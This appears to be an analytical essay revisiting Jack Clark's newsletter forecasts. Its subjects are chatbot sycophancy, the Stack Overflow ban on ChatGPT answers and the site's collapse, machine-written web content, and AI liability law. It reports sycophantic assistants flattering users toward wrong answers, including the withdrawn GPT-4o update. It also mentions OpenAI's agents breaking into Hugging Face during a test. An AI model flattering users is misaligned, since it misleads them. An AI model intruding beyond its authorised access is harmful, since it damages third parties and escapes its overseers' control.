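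When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version of the assistant ended up right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary version 59.6%. Users still preferred the ordinary version, which is a problem for any company that relies on user ratings. They may have been reacting to its warmer tone, because the experiment did not separate the effect of tone from that of agreement.

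### Has the news become personal?

A flattering chatbot falls far short of "The Personal Times", because agreeing with someone's opinion is different from giving them their own version of the day's news. The story also misdescribes how developers usually practise RLHF. They pool many people's ratings and train one model on them, which should produce something close to an average taste. To fit the news to each reader, a system would also need to know that reader's preferences. Sycophancy provides some of this tailoring, because a single model can give different answers to people who reveal different views.

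None of these experiments tested news reading, but some covered politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied four political topics with 3,285 people. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study, though deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed three policy questions and changed their opinions at about the same rate whichever version they talked to. These results count against the idea that ordinary chatbots are already polarizing people politically, but they come from short conversations and can't rule out a slow change over years of use.

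A direct test would have one assistant write an account of the same event for each of many different users, compare the accounts, and then ask the readers what had happened. If they disagreed about the facts, that would be reality collapse in Clark's sense, while if they agreed on the facts but felt differently about them, the result would match the train in his story. The year in which he set the story has arrived, and without such a test there is little evidence either way.

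Companies have at least moved towards more personal assistants. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities and more ways to adjust ChatGPT. It also wanted the default to reflect different cultural values around the world, similar to Clark's forecast of a model that changes with its market. But these plans concerned how the assistant behaves, and OpenAI intended users to make many of the choices themselves.

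## The view that mass use harms shared resources before rules are ready

A flattering assistant mainly affects its user, but Clark's one news item about ChatGPT, in issue 312, was about harm to other people. It covered Stack Overflow's temporary ban on ChatGPT's answers, and he predicted that many other shared resources would have the same problem.

### The ban on ChatGPT answers

Stack Overflow's moderators imposed the ban on 5 December 2022, five days after the launch. They explained that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked as though they might be good, and that anyone could produce one with almost no effort. To find the mistake, someone who knew the subject had to read the answer closely. If a wrong answer took one minute to post and ten to check, people would spend about 17 hours posting a thousand of them, and volunteers would spend about 167 hours checking them. Stack Overflow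 had received thousands, more than the moderators could judge one at a time, so they decided to act against users they suspected of using ChatGPT, even if a particular post was acceptable.

Clark called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which people who each gain a little from a shared resource ruin it together. He compared it to climate change, and wrote of people pouring "mine tailings into the common digital river". He expected new AI tools to keep producing large amounts of low-grade material, much as spammers had already filled Google's results with machine-made pages. But he added that these systems might be better than humans within a few years, which would have its own "wild implications".

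The comparison with climate change fits because each person who posts a bad answer suffers almost none of the harm. It fits less well because a website can delete bad answers and suspend the people who post them. Stack Overflow also had a rule ready in five days. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the current text of the ban, explains that the rule began as temporary because the few moderators around that weekend didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. The ban is still in force and now covers all generative AI, including using it to reword your own answer.

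The rule was hard to enforce. In 2023 the moderators went on strike because the company had stopped them from removing AI-generated posts. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that the company gave way after negotiations. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), a study of the network that includes Stack Overflow, found that words typical of language models became more common in answers, particularly on sites with a lot of code. Newcomers were not the only cause, since the rise among 9,573 authors who had posted regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release was about 60% as large as the overall rise. Some of these authors may have picked up the words by reading machine text rather than pasting it, and the data exclude answers that moderators had deleted.

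The ban may also have reduced participation. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban's effects, reports that answers received more upvotes afterwards, but users posted less often and fewer people contributed for the first time.

### OpenAI's case for public release

OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a free preview partly to learn about the model's weaknesses from the public. It argued that lessons from releasing earlier models had made this one safer. The argument has some merit, since users exposed the GPT-4o update's flattery within days, after the update had passed OpenAI's own tests.

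Stack Overflow's experience only partly supports OpenAI's argument. OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers and had said so in its launch post. It could not have learned in a laboratory how many people would post those answers on a public site without checking them. But the volunteers who then had to check them had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI might have learned the same thing with less burden on them if it had admitted users gradually or warned the sites most likely to receive the answers.

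### Proof of humanity and the machine-written web

A week earlier, Clark had imagined one response to this kind of pollution in "Reality Authentication", the story in issue 311. In 2034, the narrator logs in to a human-only part of the internet by spitting into a cup attached to a computer. There, the narrator plays in an all-human gaming league and talks to a therapist who is working without his AI "augment". The regular internet is faster but full of "Attention Harvesters", and the narrator pays for protection before browsing it. In his notes, Clark lists ChatGPT alongside the thought that the rich will always have a retreat while the poor have to live with the experiments.

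The spit test proves that a person is present, but not that the person wrote what they post. Stack Overflow's bad answers came from people pasting text into ordinary accounts, and those people would all have passed the test.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

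Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag can't be taken at face value. The basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector catches 90% of AI pages, wrongly flags 5% of human ones and flags 25% of all pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation that combined two detectors and let their error rates vary by language, type of site and length of text. They estimated the false alarm rates partly from pages that predate ChatGPT.

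Machine text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 11.6% on the few hundred sites best connected to the rest of the web, such as the Internet Archive and Wikimedia, and at 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal sites. Government and university sites also have less of it than commercial ones. Part of the internet is therefore cleaner, as in Clark's story, but much of that part is free to read and nobody has to prove that they are human to enter.

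These figures do not measure how much damage AI has done. A dog-walking service's home page that was tidied up with a chatbot counts the same as a page of spam. Clark's forecast was about low-grade material, so testing it would require measuring whether the machine-written pages are worse than the pages they replaced.

### From bad answers to fewer questions

On Stack Overflow, the loss of users has turned out to be a bigger problem than pollution. Users asked 109,120 questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German trade site. The counts vary with the date of the query and omit deleted questions, but these effects could not account for a fall of 99%.

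Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. The site had its busiest month in March 2014, with about 207,000 questions, and had lost almost half of that by the time ChatGPT came out. Many programmers blame the decline on moderators who closed questions quickly and were harsh with beginners. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. The site still received 1.3 million questions in 2022, but that fell to 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. Unfriendly moderation was an old problem, so it can't explain why the fall became so steep after 2022, though it may explain why people were so ready to leave.

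*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. One was in Russian and one in Chinese, for users in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

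The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. If posts fell from 100 to 75 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, Stack Overflow would have 75/90 of the expected posts, a shortfall of 17%. The team applied the method to the logarithms of weekly posts, from 48 weeks before the release to 25 weeks after it. The estimated effect was −0.163, which means Stack Overflow had on average about 15% fewer posts than expected (e^(−0.163) ≈ 0.85). The shortfall grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023.

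The true effect may have been larger, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway. But Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers one week after the study starts measuring the effect. If the ban discouraged people from posting, as *Unraveling the Impact* suggests, the comparison counts that loss as part of ChatGPT's effect. The estimate for questions alone was smaller, at 10%, and less certain.

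Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the balance of upvotes and downvotes hardly changed, so they saw no sign that ChatGPT had removed only the worst posts. Posts fell by 8% among first-time users, by about 22% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and by about 15% among experts with more than 100. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), a later University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

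Easy questions have declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly in popular subjects, where models had plenty of training data.

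Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists is true only of its share of questions. If their percentages hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. The fall in total questions also makes an earlier finding look weaker. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of data up to 2023, in which questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, around ChatGPT's debut. That increase is larger than the total number of questions the site now gets in a month.

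The loss has not spread to every forum. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities. It found no decline and could rule out one larger than 3.4%. People may go to Reddit for other people's experiences as well as for correct answers, and a chatbot is a poorer substitute for those experiences.

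### When the answers became good

Clark's caveat explains this better than his warning does. He feared that bad answers would displace good ones, but programmers seem to have left mainly because the chatbots' answers became good enough. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey said they visited less often for simple questions. Most Stack Overflow questions are far smaller than the 12-hour tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half the time in METR's tests. The ban's text still includes the claim that AI answers are too often wrong, but most of it was written in 2022, so it is poor evidence about current models.

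A programmer who asks a chatbot probably gets a faster answer, but, as KIberblick points out, the solution stays in that person's chat history, where others with the same problem can't find it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that this would also deprive future models of training data. Models have kept getting better at programming while the supply of new questions collapsed, so the shortage has not held them back much so far. It could matter more for new programming tools, which people have never discussed much in public.

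In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) responded by announcing Stack Overflow for Agents, a site where AI agents post solutions and report whether other agents' solutions worked. Each agent is tied to its human owner's reputation and is instructed to show the owner a draft before publishing. The company, which has a commercial interest in the new site, wrote that plausible answers had become easy to produce but not easy to check, the problem the moderators had described in 2022. Its users were hostile, and Velosa (2026), in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, reported that the announcement stood at minus 48 votes on Stack Overflow's own forum.

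Nothing in issue 312 suggested that change would come this quickly. Its first item was a McKinsey survey in which 50% of firms had adopted AI in at least one part of their business, down from 58% in 2019. Clark thought the slow pace was perhaps the most surprising finding, and supposed that AI had little relevance to many organisations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The survey counted firms and OpenAI counted users, which matters because an employee could open ChatGPT in a browser without waiting for their firm to adopt AI.

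### Negligence and liability

Clark did think that lawmakers should start early. In issue 312, after joining a panel in Brussels at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, he wrote that it was worth discussing what "negligence or liability standards" should apply to developers of "super-intelligent AI systems". He argued that policy takes a long time to write and that such systems might arrive soon. He did not say which standard he favoured, and any standard would affect him as a co-founder of Anthropic.

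Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If Clark was right that developers don't know what their models can do, a developer accused of negligence could argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Strict liability removes that defence, but it could also discourage a careful company from releasing something useful.

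Neither standard would have helped Stack Overflow much. Thousands of people posted the bad answers, and the volunteers lost unpaid time, for which courts rarely award damages. Liability works best when an identifiable victim has a measurable loss, and damage to a shared resource often has no such victim.

The European Commission had proposed two laws on the subject in September 2022, before Clark's visit. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

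The other law, a revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes injury, property damage or loss of personal data files. The victim still has to show that the product was defective. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, more than four years after the Commission proposed it. ChatGPT went from launch to more than a billion users in less time, which supports Clark's point about how long policy takes.

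The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so an American court may have to consider what a careful developer should foresee. The case is closer to the powerful systems Clark had in mind in Brussels than to the Stack Overflow ban, because the harm came from the developer's own test. Even a clear win for California would not settle who should pay when millions of users each do a little damage.

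### GPT-JT and rules for a few developers

Such rules are easiest to apply if only a few companies can build powerful models. In issue 311, Clark had suggested that this might change, citing GPT-JT, which Together had trained over internet links of 1 gigabit per second. He called it "an attack on the political economy of AI", because groups without a supercomputer might pool their machines to train models.

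Slow links are a serious obstacle to training one model across many computers, because the computers must keep exchanging their adjustments to its parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of adjustments for GPT-JT's 6 billion parameters comes to 12 gigabytes, or 96 gigabits, and takes 96 seconds to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. If the machines did this after each of 10,000 training steps, sending data alone would take 11 days. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, like those in large data centres, would need about a quarter of a second per step. Together avoided the problem by greatly reducing how much data the machines had to send.

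Clark's headline, "AI centralization just got less likely", overstated the evidence from GPT-JT. Together had started from GPT-J, an existing open model, so the scattered machines did only the further training. Clark noted that the model was tiny and said it was unclear whether such groups could match the largest AI developers. He also wondered whether China could use the method to get round American limits on exports of advanced chips. Pooling computers would reduce the need to have the chips in one place, but a large model would still need many of them.

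In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used decentralised training to build INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines spread over three continents. Unlike GPT-JT, which started from an existing model, INTELLECT-1 was trained from scratch, but GPT-3 was already more than 17 times as large in 2020. The strongest models in 2026 still come from a few companies with enormous data centres, so rules aimed at those companies would cover the systems Clark was talking about in Brussels.

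If scattered groups did catch up, plaintiffs would have trouble finding someone to sue under liability law. Hundreds of people might each have lent a computer, and a court would have to decide which of them owed the public a duty of care. The EU's new directive would often not apply, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that built such a model into a product it sold could still be liable, so businesses using the model would be easier to hold liable than the people who had trained it.
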